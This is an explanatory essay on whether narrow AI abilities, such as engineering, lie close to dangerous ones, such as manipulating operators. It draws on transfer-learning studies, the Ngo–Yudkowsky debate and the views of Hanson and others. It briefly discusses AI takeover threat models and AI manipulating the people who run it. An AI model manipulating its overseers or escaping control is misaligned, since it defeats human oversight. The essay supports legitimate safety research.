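# How close is narrow AI competence to general competence?

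## What it means for two abilities to be close

General intelligence is the ability to learn and act in a very wide range of subjects, including ones the learner was not designed for. Humans have this ability to a high degree. The same person can learn both sailing and bookkeeping, though neither is instinctive. A narrow system, such as a chess program, is competent in one subject or a few and cannot readily learn others.

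Many proposals for safe AI depend on whether an AI can do something people want, such as designing a better battery, without being nearly able to do something they fear, such as manipulating the people who run it. If the two abilities are far apart, a developer can build the useful system, and a failure in its safeguards does limited harm because the system lacks the dangerous ability. If the useful system is only a small step from the dangerous ability, safety depends entirely on the safeguards.

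Four claims about particular pairs of abilities have had serious defenders:

- An Oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, is not easy to turn into an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions to bring about outcomes. Good prediction needs only a fraction of an agent's abilities.
- A plan generator, which writes plans for people to carry out and takes no other action, solves less dangerous problems than a general agent does and is not the immediate neighbour of a dangerous one.
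- Technology that developers build to assist people, with a person approving or performing each important step (a "human in the loop"), does not at once yield autonomous systems that can do without people.
- An AI can be a superb engineer at a given moment and still be poor at human psychology, because knowing about materials does not require knowing about minds.

The claims are independent. Someone can accept that an engineer may know nothing about psychology and still think that a plan generator needs only a way to carry out its plans to be an agent. But people who disagree about one claim tend to disagree about the rest, largely because they disagree about shared subproblems, which are pieces of mental work, such as planning or forming hypotheses, that many seemingly different tasks require.

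### Domains and natural designs

The usual unit in this debate is the cognitive domain. LessWrong's *Cognitive domain*, a reference entry on a forum about rationality and AI, defines a domain as any class of problems that an algorithm or agent reasons about. One domain can contain another. For example, a robotic car works in the domain of driving legally and safely through a city, while its route planner works in the much smaller domain of finding efficient paths through a graph.

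Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains* adds the condition that the ideas inside a domain interact mainly with each other and less with ideas outside it. (Arbital was an explanatory website where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of his vocabulary for AI alignment.) Arbital calls a domain an "allegedly" compact unit of knowledge, and the qualifier is apt because people often disagree about whether a given subject is compact.

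Arbital defines two domains as separate if it is possible to reason well about at least one of them without knowing about the other. This requirement is weak because it only has to hold in one direction. Arithmetic and accountancy are separate in this sense, because a child can do sums without knowing about depreciation, but no one can keep accounts without doing sums. If accountancy were the useful skill and arithmetic the dangerous one, an AI that could keep accounts would also have the dangerous skill, even though the two domains count as separate.

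According to Arbital, how separate two abilities are also depends on what the system is assumed to know already. If it can already read English and understands everyday objects, tax law and gardening look like distinct subjects. If nothing is assumed, the two subjects share a great deal, since the system has to learn to read before it can learn either from a book.

The distance between two abilities also depends on the AI design. In the space of possible designs, two are close if a small change turns one into the other. For almost any two abilities, some possible design has the first but not the second, if only because an engineer could block the second on purpose. The debate is therefore about natural designs, meaning those that ordinary development would reach first for a task, with nothing added to block other abilities.

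### Blue cars, tic-tac-toe and a scrambled string

Driving blue cars and driving red cars are about as close as two abilities can get. Staying in lane and braking for a child do not depend on the car's color. As Arbital points out, for almost anything one might want to do with a blue car, the simplest or most easily discovered method also works on a red one.

Driving blue cars and driving red cars are not strictly identical tasks, since the cars go to different places and no two journeys pose exactly the same problems. The abilities are still close, because a system that has to drive any customer's blue car cannot know beforehand which roads it will meet. It has to cope with an open range of roads, which includes any that the red cars will meet.

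A designer who wanted a system that could drive only blue cars would need to add something, such as a camera check that stops the car if the bonnet is red. Without the check, the system could already drive red cars, so Arbital counts the two abilities as separated only by the work of finding and deleting it.

Tic-tac-toe and general reasoning are at the other extreme. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements, and a short program can follow every line of play to its end and never lose. Nothing in that program would help it read a sentence, and an engineer who wanted a general reasoner would have to build one from scratch.

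Nobody disputes that a program can master tic-tac-toe without general intelligence, but Go was a surprise because some serious people had expected superhuman play to require general AI. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by planning only over legal moves. It had no model of telephones or sleep, so its plans could not include calling Lee late at night to keep him awake.

Generality also has a limit, since a trivial program can answer some questions that a general mind can't feasibly work out. A cryptographic hash function turns a string into a scrambled code of fixed length. Computing the code is quick, but as far as anyone knows, working back from the code to the string is infeasible. Suppose someone picks 256 random bits, computes their hash, and writes a program that prints those bits on request. The program can immediately give a string with that hash. Unless it could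 read the answer inside the program, a general mind would have to search through about 2^256 candidates (roughly 10^77), more than any computer that fits inside the physical universe could get through.

A toy can solve some problems that the most capable general system does not, but this does not show that general intelligence is an illusion. People who cannot reverse a hash can still learn a vast range of subjects that chimpanzees cannot, and something must explain that difference.

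### General intelligence, human level and IQ

The hash example is relevant to a public dispute over the word "general". In late 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is itself highly specialised. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

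Goldfeder and colleagues continued the argument in a paper covered by The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*. They hold that the brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems. Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected that similar arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. The objection succeeds if "general" means able to learn very widely, because a mind can fail at nearly every conceivable problem, including hash reversal, and still be able to learn most of the subjects people have found a use for.

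LeCun's complaint about usage is fairer, because "general" and "human-level" do mean different things. Yudkowsky, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, defines the term as a machine form of the more widely applicable intelligence that sets humans apart from chimpanzees, which doesn't specify a level of skill. People also have evolved adaptations for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. A machine without those adaptations might learn as widely as a person and still do most things worse.

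*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates two measures. Capability is how much an agent can do, and generality is how its successes are spread over tasks of different difficulty. An agent that solves every task up to a modest difficulty and none beyond it is weak but highly general. The opposite is an agent that solves a scattering of very hard tasks but fails at easy ones.

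None of this yields a formal definition that everyone accepts. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its account has no way to quantify challenges and environments. It relies instead on the observation that people build moon rockets, even though no ancestor's genes held instructions for doing so.

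IQ tests rank people against one another, and the general factor that statisticians extract from the results describes variation within one species. That factor can help predict which people will reason better, but it doesn't explain what makes humans able to reason at all.

How fast AI improves is also a separate question. An AI with no deep general algorithm could still far surpass people because it runs thousands of times faster and its copies share information more quickly than speech allows. Or a system that is very good at programming could write itself one specialised module after another, and become superhuman at many things that have no underlying ability in common. Understandably, people who believe that abilities are close do tend to expect fast improvement, because if many domains rest on the same subproblems, getting better at those subproblems improves performance in all of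 them at once.

### Four questions in one

The question "Can an AI do X without being nearly able to do Y?" has at least four meanings, and people misunderstand each other because they answer different ones.

One question is whether a system could have ability X without ability Y. Usually it could. For example, one can imagine a gigantic table of good answers to engineering questions that contains nothing else. The exceptions are pairs in which Y is part of X, as subtraction is part of long division. Because X without Y is possible for most pairs, knowing that it is possible is little help in predicting what people will build.

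A more practical question is which design developers would reach first. The answer depends on the tasks and on the methods and data available at the time. To translate between French and English, a team in 1985 might have written grammar rules for that pair alone, whereas a team today would probably start from a model already trained on dozens of languages.

Closeness can also mean how little extra training a system with ability X needs to gain ability Y. Developers train current systems in stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they feed a model massive amounts of varied data to give it a broad base of information. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a specific dataset to improve it in one area. In reinforcement learning, they reward it for outputs they want and penalise it for outputs they don't. When AI researchers speak of the distance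 between tasks, they generally mean how much more of this training a model needs to go from doing one to doing the other.

Finally, closeness can be measured by how small an outside change gives a system ability Y, with no further training. Such changes include deleting a safety check, connecting a model to a tool, and adding a few lines of code that feed the model's output back to it.

Two abilities can be very close in one sense and far apart in another. The system that drives only blue cars because of a camera check could be built, but no one would build it before one that could drive other cars too. Deleting the check would let it drive red cars with no further training. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm for chess and Go, so the two players are very similar in design. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random play, and a finished chess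 network would have to learn Go from scratch.

The four claims also address more than one question. "Not easy to turn into an agent" concerns extra training and outside modification. "Does not at once yield autonomous systems" concerns the order and pace of development. The claim that the engineer need not *already* know psychology covers only a given moment. It leaves open how fast the engineer could learn psychology, so even if it knows none today, it could know an alarming amount next week.

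### A formula for the saving

The training version of the question has a simple measure. Let C(Y) be the cost of training a system to some fixed standard at Y, and let C(Y given X) be the cost of reaching the same standard when the system is already good at X. Then:

saving from X to Y = 1 − C(Y given X) / C(Y)

A saving of 1 means that learning X is enough to gain Y too, and a saving of 0 means that learning X doesn't help with learning Y. The saving can also be negative, which means that learning X makes Y harder to learn.

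How close two abilities are can depend on which one a system learns first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning to design bridges from scratch takes 1,000 units of training and learning to check other people's bridge drawings for errors takes 100. The two tasks share 80 units of training, in skills such as reading drawings and estimating loads. A system that can already design bridges needs 20 more units to learn checking, which is 80 per cent less than from scratch. A system that can already check drawings needs 920 more units to learn design, which is only 8 per cent less than from scratch.

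For safety, the amount of learning still needed (20 units or 920) often matters more than the percentage. Tic-tac-toe takes so little learning that any system able to learn at all is close to it, even if none of its existing abilities help.

The saving also depends on where training starts. Suppose it starts from a pretrained model that has already mastered 70 of the 80 common units. Learning to check drawings then takes 30 more units from that base, or 20 for a system that can also design bridges, so the saving drops from 80 per cent to 33. The tasks haven't changed, but the pretrained model has already learned most of what they share. Experiments that begin with a pretrained model, as most now do, can therefore make two tasks look less related than they are.

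### Distances that researchers have measured

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured almost exactly this saving, in terms of data, in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained language models to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text, and calculated how much extra Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to do as well as a pretrained one. For models with 40 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and 300,000 characters of Python to learn from, the extra Python needed was about 1,000 times the amount the pretrained model saw. Under the formula, that is a saving of about 99.9 per cent, not counting the resources used in pretraining.

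That figure is not a fixed distance between English and Python. Where Python data were scarce, Hernandez and colleagues found that the amount of data transferred followed a power law:

D_T = k · (D_F)^0.18 · N^0.38

D_T is the amount of Python that the English pretraining was equivalent to, D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by about 2.4. Using ten times more Python for fine-tuning multiplies it by only 1.5, so pretraining saves a smaller share of the Python needed as the fine-tuning dataset grows. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models did worse with pretraining than when trained from scratch, which Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. They tested transfer only to Python, so the exact exponents may not carry over to other subjects.

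Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tried to isolate the part of the distance that no amount of pretraining removes. He fitted the error L of a 2.8-billion-parameter model to this equation:

L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the error that would remain however large p and f became. As p grows, the first term in the bracket vanishes, leaving only G, the "transfer gap". Barnett's estimate of G was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia of fictional people. It was 0.55 for the genome of a house cat and 1.31 for a statistics textbook, so by this measure the genome is closer to ordinary internet text than the textbook is. Barnett suspects that the genome has little structure the model could learn, since its E was the highest of the five datasets.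 A small gap can therefore mean either that two subjects are alike or that there is not much to learn in the second one.

Experiments also show that direction matters, and more strongly than in the bridge example. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters in 751 runs, using mixtures of eight question types. Most of the runs drew on a single collection of papers about motor control. On the largest model, replacing an average training task with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require chaining facts together, by 5.3 percentage points. Adding multi-hop questions to the mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. The effect clearly reversed sign in only 3 of 28 pairs on one model family and 4 on the other, but shared work alone cannot explain any of these reversals, because it never makes performance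 worse.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Siboni and Rostami limited every training run to 6,000 examples, so adding a task left fewer examples for the others, and the harm might be milder with more training data. They also scored responses with an automatic rule that compared them to answers written by another AI model.

*Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of the same lopsidedness across four benchmarks and eleven languages. Fine-tuning on one task in one language helped the others on balance, but very unevenly. Some tasks and languages improved whatever the source, while others stayed relatively isolated. *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) mapped transfer among 26 vision tasks and used the map to cut the labelled data needed for a set of ten by about two thirds, with nearly the same performance.

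Other researchers have sought a definition of distance that does not require training a model for every pair of tasks. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini and colleagues, 2019) defines the distance from one task to another as the length of the shortest program that turns a good, compact model of the first into a good, compact model of the second. If the first task has several such models, the definition uses the one that needs the longest program. The measure is deliberately asymmetric, because a simple task is easier to learn from a complex one than the reverse. No one can compute the shortest program in general, so for real networks the paper substitutes an estimate of the information in the network's parameters. *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks* (Gao and Chaudhari, 2020) instead measures the length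 of the path that a network's parameters travel as one task gradually changes into the other. This length correlates strongly with the difficulty of fine-tuning.

These measures have to capture more than the resemblance between tasks. *Task2Vec* (2019) notes that pretraining on a large and varied image collection often works better than starting from a dataset that is closer to the target but no richer. A broad system can therefore be closer to a specialty than a system specialized in a similar task. Achille and colleagues add that some tasks are close by their measure, yet ordinary training, which changes a network in small steps, does not get from one to the other. Their distance is a lower bound on the difficulty of moving between tasks, and the actual difficulty can be much higher.

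These studies all compare pairs such as English and Python, or two ways of labelling photographs. None measures how close engineering is to psychology. Applying the formula to that pair would require a strong engineering system that had never learned about people. Such a system would be hard to find, because developers pretrain their models on text that people wrote, much of it about other people.

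## The case that general intelligence makes the distances short

Nobody has measured how far competence in engineering is from competence in psychology, so people who argue about such distances usually start from humans, the one very general learner they know. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the human example that many of the distances that matter for safety are short. They expect a system that is good enough at a hard real-world task, such as designing machines out of individual molecules, to be a small step from other abilities, including dangerous ones.

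The fullest record of this view is a debate that Ngo and Yudkowsky held in writing in September 2021, with Soares as moderator. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, took the more hopeful side. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument, because what he says depends on where the other person is stuck. Several of the replies do build on each other, though:

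1. Humans do far better than chimpanzees at a great many unrelated tasks, and natural selection never favoured anyone for doing most of them.
2. Those tasks must therefore have subproblems in common, at least in the way that humans solve them.
3. When a hard task contains many subproblems, a search for ways to do it tends to reach overlapping patterns that solve them all before it reaches a separate solution for each.
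4. So a developer who trains a system hard enough on one such task also gets abilities at others by default, unless someone does extra work to prevent it.

### No part of the brain for designing cars

A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that people have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in vehicles they designed, even though their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

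Evolution could not have prepared people for each of these feats separately. Yudkowsky had made this point in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, saying that the human brain has a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex, but no "Car Design Cortex". People who design cars must use machinery that evolved for something else. Since people can also use that machinery to learn law or plumbing, much of it must serve many purposes.

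The comparison with chimpanzees appears more often in arguments about power than in arguments about distance. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post that questions the analogy, describes the argument that smarter machines might control the future of humans, just as humans, who are like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, control the future of chimpanzees. The argument about distance depends only on the claim that humans pulled ahead on many tasks at once.

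Yudkowsky also guesses at how evolution produced such machinery without a wide range of tasks. Perhaps a preference for mates who chipped neat flint handaxes made early humans somewhat cleverer. Outwitting other people then became a large advantage, which favoured the ability to model other minds, and people could use the same ability to model their own. The environment was the same savannah throughout, and the only test was survival and reproduction. Yet the genes that helped with flint and scheming also let people build nuclear power plants, which they were never selected to do. The details are guesswork, but if the story is even roughly right, a developer can't count on a small range of training tasks to keep a system narrow.

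The speed of history is also evidence that the distances are short. In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky remarked that little seems to separate a species barely smart enough to invent farming from one barely smart enough to invent computers. If inventing computers had required its own mental faculty, evolution would have had only about ten thousand years to produce it. He acknowledged that selection may have acted quickly over the last few thousand years, which would weaken the argument. Ngo thought that specialised instincts could still make a species very capable. In his view, evolution could produce creatures with features for football, art or music that would beat the mathematician John von Neumann at all of them.

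Yudkowsky admitted that he has had little luck explaining what this common work is, and he suspects that people need to work through exercises before they can see the same structure in many places. In his example from science, a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and then find an experiment whose result would depend on which one is true. Finding the experiment means choosing an action by its consequences, which is also how people plan a robbery or a holiday. For inventing nanotechnology he listed further requirements, such as discarding generalisations that governed one's earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. He asked why a system that could do all this in unfamiliar subjects would not also notice that the world contains people.

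The evidence from humans suggests that people use common machinery for many tasks, but it doesn't show that the tasks require it. People play chess with their general faculties, for example, and lose to chess programs that have no such faculties. To extend the argument from human minds to machines, Yudkowsky needs the further claim about what a search reaches first.

### The cultural explanation

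Some comparative psychologists and anthropologists explain the human lead differently. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about the physical world, such as comparing quantities or finding a hidden reward, but were far ahead of both apes on social problems, such as copying a solution someone had just demonstrated. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special talent for learning from each other, which gives them access to what their group already knows.

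The anthropologist Joseph Henrich draws the larger conclusion in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that much of what looks like the power of an individual mind is the accumulated work of millions of people. He describes European explorers who had the same brains as the local people but starved because they didn't know how to find and prepare the food there. The locals lived well on know-how that had built up over many generations, much of it without anyone understanding why it worked.

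Even if both works are right, humans must still have some ability that chimpanzees lack. Chimpanzees that psychologists raised in human homes learned only a small part of what a child learns. Toddlers are also a poor guide to adults, since a general advantage could appear later in childhood. Somebody also had to make the discoveries that others copied. Ngo himself observed that tinkering might produce a better plough but would never have produced the theory of relativity.

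The cultural explanation changes the common subproblem to learning from others. If people excel at many tasks because they are good at this, then engineering and psychology are close for anyone who has teachers in both, but skill at one brings no skill at the other without a teacher. That would be reassuring about a system that had to work out psychology for itself, but much less so about a language model, which can learn both subjects from its training text.

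Ngo said he had once found it fairly compelling that AI would shoot ahead because humans had. He became less convinced when he learned how much of the human jump came from a sharp cultural shift. He thought the shift was sharp because early humans had no other intelligent species to learn a culture from, whereas people will be there to do whatever AI can't yet do. Yudkowsky replied that complicated histories tend to contain thresholds, and that the history of AI looks smooth only because nobody knows it yet. This exchange is about how suddenly abilities arrive, which is a separate question from how close they are.

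Research on other animals supports a weaker form of the claim that tasks share machinery. In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed tests in which individual rodents and primates that did well on one task also tended to do well on others. They found the results consistent with general intelligence, but warned that a statistical factor needs further tests before anyone can treat it as an ability. They also favoured a version of the cultural explanation, in which animals build many of their skills with the help of others. If they are right, general intelligence and learning from others developed together, and some generality is much older than humans. This fits the view that generality comes in degrees, but it doesn't settle what put humans so far ahead.

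### Why a search might reach the general solution first

Common subproblems would matter less if developers usually reached specialised solutions first. Ngo asked why training should favour strong general minds over other systems that score just as well. Yudkowsky answered that it depends on how strongly training optimises the system. He said that some tasks are difficult because they contain many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is with patterns that overlap and fit together. He argued that many ways of ordering the search would find such patterns before finding a separate solution for each subproblem.

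If Anyone Builds It illustrates the difference with two drivers who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises each route she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere, and she would have a head start at designing the streets of another town. To see when each method pays, suppose (with invented numbers) that memorising a route takes 10 minutes. Learning the map takes 300 minutes, and planning each route from it takes 1 more. For n routes the costs are:

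memorising: 10n

map: 300 + n

The map is more efficient when n is greater than 300/9, or about 33. Six places have 30 one-way trips between them, so Alice's method is more efficient there, but seven places have 42, which makes Beth's more efficient. This is why someone can accept that the easiest tic-tac-toe program is specialised and still expect the easiest good engineer to be general, since an engineer meets far more kinds of problem.

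The time it takes to practise each problem matters as well as the number of problems. If memorising a route took 2 minutes instead of 10, the map would save time only if you needed more than 300 routes. A computer is in a similar position whenever it can easily practise a task millions of times.

These sums compare finished methods, but gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, has to build a method in small steps that reduce error. If a half-built general method were useless, gradient descent might pile up special cases and never complete it. *The Road to Wanting*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites evolution as evidence that the halfway stages are useful. A bigger brain uses more energy, so if extra flexibility had been useless until an animal reached the human level, a mouse's brain would have stayed as small as a spider's.

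The same page describes a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched more than a century ago. The wasp would leave a dead cricket at the entrance to her burrow, go in to inspect it, and come out to fetch the cricket. Each time Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He reported that he could make her do this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in, and this small departure from a fixed routine saved her a great deal of work.

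Ngo named an important difference between brains and neural networks that affects this argument. Humans face what he called a genomic bottleneck: a child inherits its parents' genes but none of the knowledge they acquired, so it has to relearn it. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to record the strength of each of the brain's many trillions of connections. Natural selection could therefore build only limited knowledge into the brain, which created strong selection pressure for brains that learn well. Ngo thought individual humans would have been much less capable of novel tasks if the bottleneck had been looser.

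Yudkowsky agreed, and he later called the bottleneck a valid reason why humans generalise. Every child has to start learning afresh, so a good way of learning is worth more than any particular set of learned solutions. A neural network has no such bottleneck during training, because it keeps its parameters from one step to the next and can go on accumulating special cases. The human record is therefore better evidence that a general solution can come first than that it usually will in a machine.

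Yudkowsky's opinion of language models was consistent with this. He described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an interaction among huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that adding more layers to the same design would not be enough for true general intelligence. He also considered GPT-3 evidence for his view over Hanson's, because it generalised more widely, and with a simpler design, than even he had argued for. Ngo agreed that it was evidence against Hanson, but thought it was also some evidence against Yudkowsky, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent.

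### What follows by default, and what doesn't

Yudkowsky's conclusion is about natural designs, the ones developers would reach first. When Ngo's summaries turned it into a claim about what any capable AI must be like, Yudkowsky corrected them. He said that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could even build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. When asked whether an AI could be good only at designing molecular machines, without also being superhuman at manipulating people, he answered "Perhaps, but not by default", and added that he didn't know how to build one.

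Yudkowsky gave some small examples of abilities that came together. He would have liked to say that a language model might learn to calculate 27 × 18 and still be unable to find the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle, but Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had shown that the two abilities were very close. Ngo had suggested that developers could produce AIs with short attention spans by training them where long ones brought no benefit. Yudkowsky pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model which, as he remembered it, had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then coped with about 4,000. This tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo. A hundredfold increase would have surprised him a little, but not Yudkowsky. In both examples the second ability is an obvious extension of the first, so they are only weak evidence about engineering and manipulation.

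Yudkowsky grants some exceptions, including Go, which AI plays at a superhuman level without general intelligence. He also said he could not have predicted that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for working out the shapes of proteins, would become possible while AI was still much less general than humans. His largest concession is that a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not an agent would plausibly be much easier to build than other strong non-agent systems. Such a prover might memorise a vast number of shallow patterns through self-play and combine them with a very deep search, without grasping mathematics as abstractly as people do.

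Yudkowsky still expected a sufficiently superhuman prover to generalise towards dangerous abilities, but more slowly and at a higher level of skill than a system trained on other work. The prover doesn't have to explain itself to anyone, because a computer can check its proofs, and it doesn't have to model the physical world. A system doing science would have to do both. He also saw no way for a prover alone to prevent the disasters he feared, which would make it less useful but no closer to general competence.

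In Go and theorem proving, a machine can generate as much practice as it needs and check every result with very little computation, which favours memorising over maps. Yudkowsky argued that inventing nanotechnology is different because it would mean working in unfamiliar subjects where simulating a billion examples would take too much computation. He argued that developers couldn't train another AI to produce the missing examples either, because they would lack the data to train that one too. His argument is therefore most convincing for tasks where practice is scarce and each problem is new, and it weakens whenever someone finds a fast and accurate way to simulate the work.

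Ngo expected people to keep finding ways to get more work out of narrow systems. Yudkowsky didn't think past successes were much of a guide, because AI will naturally master the tasks that need the least depth first. Go turned out to need less depth than many people had thought, and for some years driving was harder for machine learning than they had hoped. The tasks AI has already mastered will therefore be disproportionately shallow. That is a good reason to be careful about extrapolating from them, but the same selection would occur whether the remaining tasks needed deep general thought or only some shallow method that nobody had found yet.

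### Two opposite biases

Yudkowsky also argues that two tasks can seem unrelated because their differences are easy to see, while the work they have in common is hidden inside whatever does them. One battery, one timing mechanism and a few gears drive both the second hand and the minute hand of a watch, but someone who has never seen inside a watch might think the hands have nothing to do with each other because they move at different speeds. He told Ngo that, in the same way, someone who knew how people reuse their reasoning about handaxes and other humans to prove theorems would find it more plausible that a theorem prover could learn to chip handaxes and manipulate humans.

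The argument relies on a rule of probability. A consistent person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold after learning more:

present estimate = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

Here p₁ is the chance of making the first possible discovery, e₁ is the estimate that would follow from it, and so on. Suppose someone thinks that two tasks have 30 per cent of their work in common, but that a proper theory of intelligence would raise the figure to either 40 or 60 per cent, with equal chances. Their estimate should already be 50 per cent. Yudkowsky holds that almost any real knowledge of how minds work would raise estimates of overlap, so people should raise them now.

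Ngo replied that ignorance can also have the opposite effect. Until people know the mechanisms behind different human abilities, they tend to lump those abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example of someone who didn't know about eyes and ears, or about the visual and auditory parts of the brain. That person would be much more inclined to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear.

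With that concession, the argument from probability no longer works in general. It requires that learning more about minds would raise estimates of overlap on average, but learning about eyes and ears lowers them. Ngo later told Yudkowsky that the details he had read about the human–chimpanzee transition had also moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky replied, in favour of his own position, that developers can run more and more of an AI, while human brains don't scale or join together. He conceded that he didn't know how to turn this into the general argument Ngo was asking about.

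The two biases have different causes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel. People overestimate the distance between abilities that look different, so Yudkowsky's warning applies to proving theorems and chipping handaxes. They also underestimate the distance between abilities they have always seen in the same creature. Ngo's warning therefore applies to understanding the world and having ambitions in it, which usually go together in people. People could make both errors about engineering and psychology, because the two seem unrelated, yet every human engineer knows a good deal about how people think and feel. Nobody knows which error is larger for that pair.

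*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives a reason to take Ngo's bias seriously. It argues that AI is likely to be superhuman in some subjects and subhuman in others, and that even within one subject it may mix superhuman insight with errors few people would make. If so, the abilities that go together in humans are a poor guide to which abilities go together in machines.

Yudkowsky also warned Ngo that he would overestimate how far AI science could go without the ability to take over the world "for as long as your model is ignorant of what they have in common". This is nearly true by definition, since anyone who overlooks something two tasks have in common will overestimate the distance between them, but it doesn't establish how much the tasks have in common. For a pair of tasks that nobody has measured, the two biases together are a reason to be less certain in both directions,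 but not to favour short distances in general.

### The case in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book relies less on a hidden structure of intelligence than the dialogues did. According to *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book's claims don't require special insight into how minds work. The supplement predicts that AI will probably acquire whatever lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities, and will go on to surpass humans. None of this requires any particular pair of abilities to be close. But someone who hopes to keep an AI narrow needs to know how close particular pairs are, and the 2021 arguments are still the relevant ones for that question.

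*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* answers that intelligence does involve many skills, but with "substantial overlap". It imagines two siblings, one better at composing music and the other at writing novels, so that neither is obviously smarter. If one were better at one thing and the other at two thousand, it would be silly to insist that they were equally smart. The example shows that people can sensibly compare minds with different skills, but it doesn't show that the two thousand skills overlap, because developers could have trained a machine on each of them separately.

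Yudkowsky and Soares thought it a reasonable guess that GPT-5 was still less general at reasoning than a human child. They wrote that the model had plausibly memorised far more shallow patterns than a child uses, while the child used deeper "mental gears" that can serve many purposes. They didn't claim to know whether closing the gap would take one new algorithm, four, or only more scale. More scale might be enough, since human brains broadly resemble chimpanzee brains but are three to four times larger.

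If their guess about GPT-5 was right, a system can have a broad range of abilities without those abilities being close together. Its skill at engineering would then be weak evidence that it could quickly learn a subject it had never practised. That should reassure a developer only a little, because a model that has learned both subjects from its training text doesn't need to use one to learn the other.

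## The case that competence is specialised

The economist Robin Hanson, when he debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected something close to a machine that is good at many subjects because it learned each one separately. He holds that ability is mostly an accumulation of particular tools and a great deal of knowledge, so there is no small core that gives a machine the rest. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that many bounded AI services can supply general capability without any of them being a general agent. The AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun argue that every intelligence, including human intelligence, is specialised to some range of problems.

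People often treat Hanson's and Drexler's arguments as the same, but one could be wrong even if the other is right. If someone discovered a small core of intelligence, Hanson would be wrong, but Drexler might not be, since developers could use the core to build services.

### Hanson and the thousands of small insights

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two men argued about "foom", Yudkowsky's word for a jump in which one AI goes far beyond everything around it in weeks or hours. Hanson objected mainly to the idea that this would happen in one place, because he expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together. The debate was largely about how fast AI would improve and how concentrated the gains would be, but Hanson's reasons also matter for how closely related different abilities are.

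One of his examples was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make tools that would help people make still better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computing professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Few people have seen so far ahead, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools, he wrote, also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

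Hanson expected minds to improve gradually, as cities do. Nobody expects a planner to find a theory that makes one city suddenly far better than all others, because a good city depends mostly on getting a lot of details right. He thought minds were similar because they also have many parts that depend intricately on each other.

Hanson's argument is a good one against sudden redesign, but it gives little reason to think an AI can be kept narrow. If the parts of a mind depend on each other as much as Hanson suggests, it may be hard to build the part that does engineering without most of the others.

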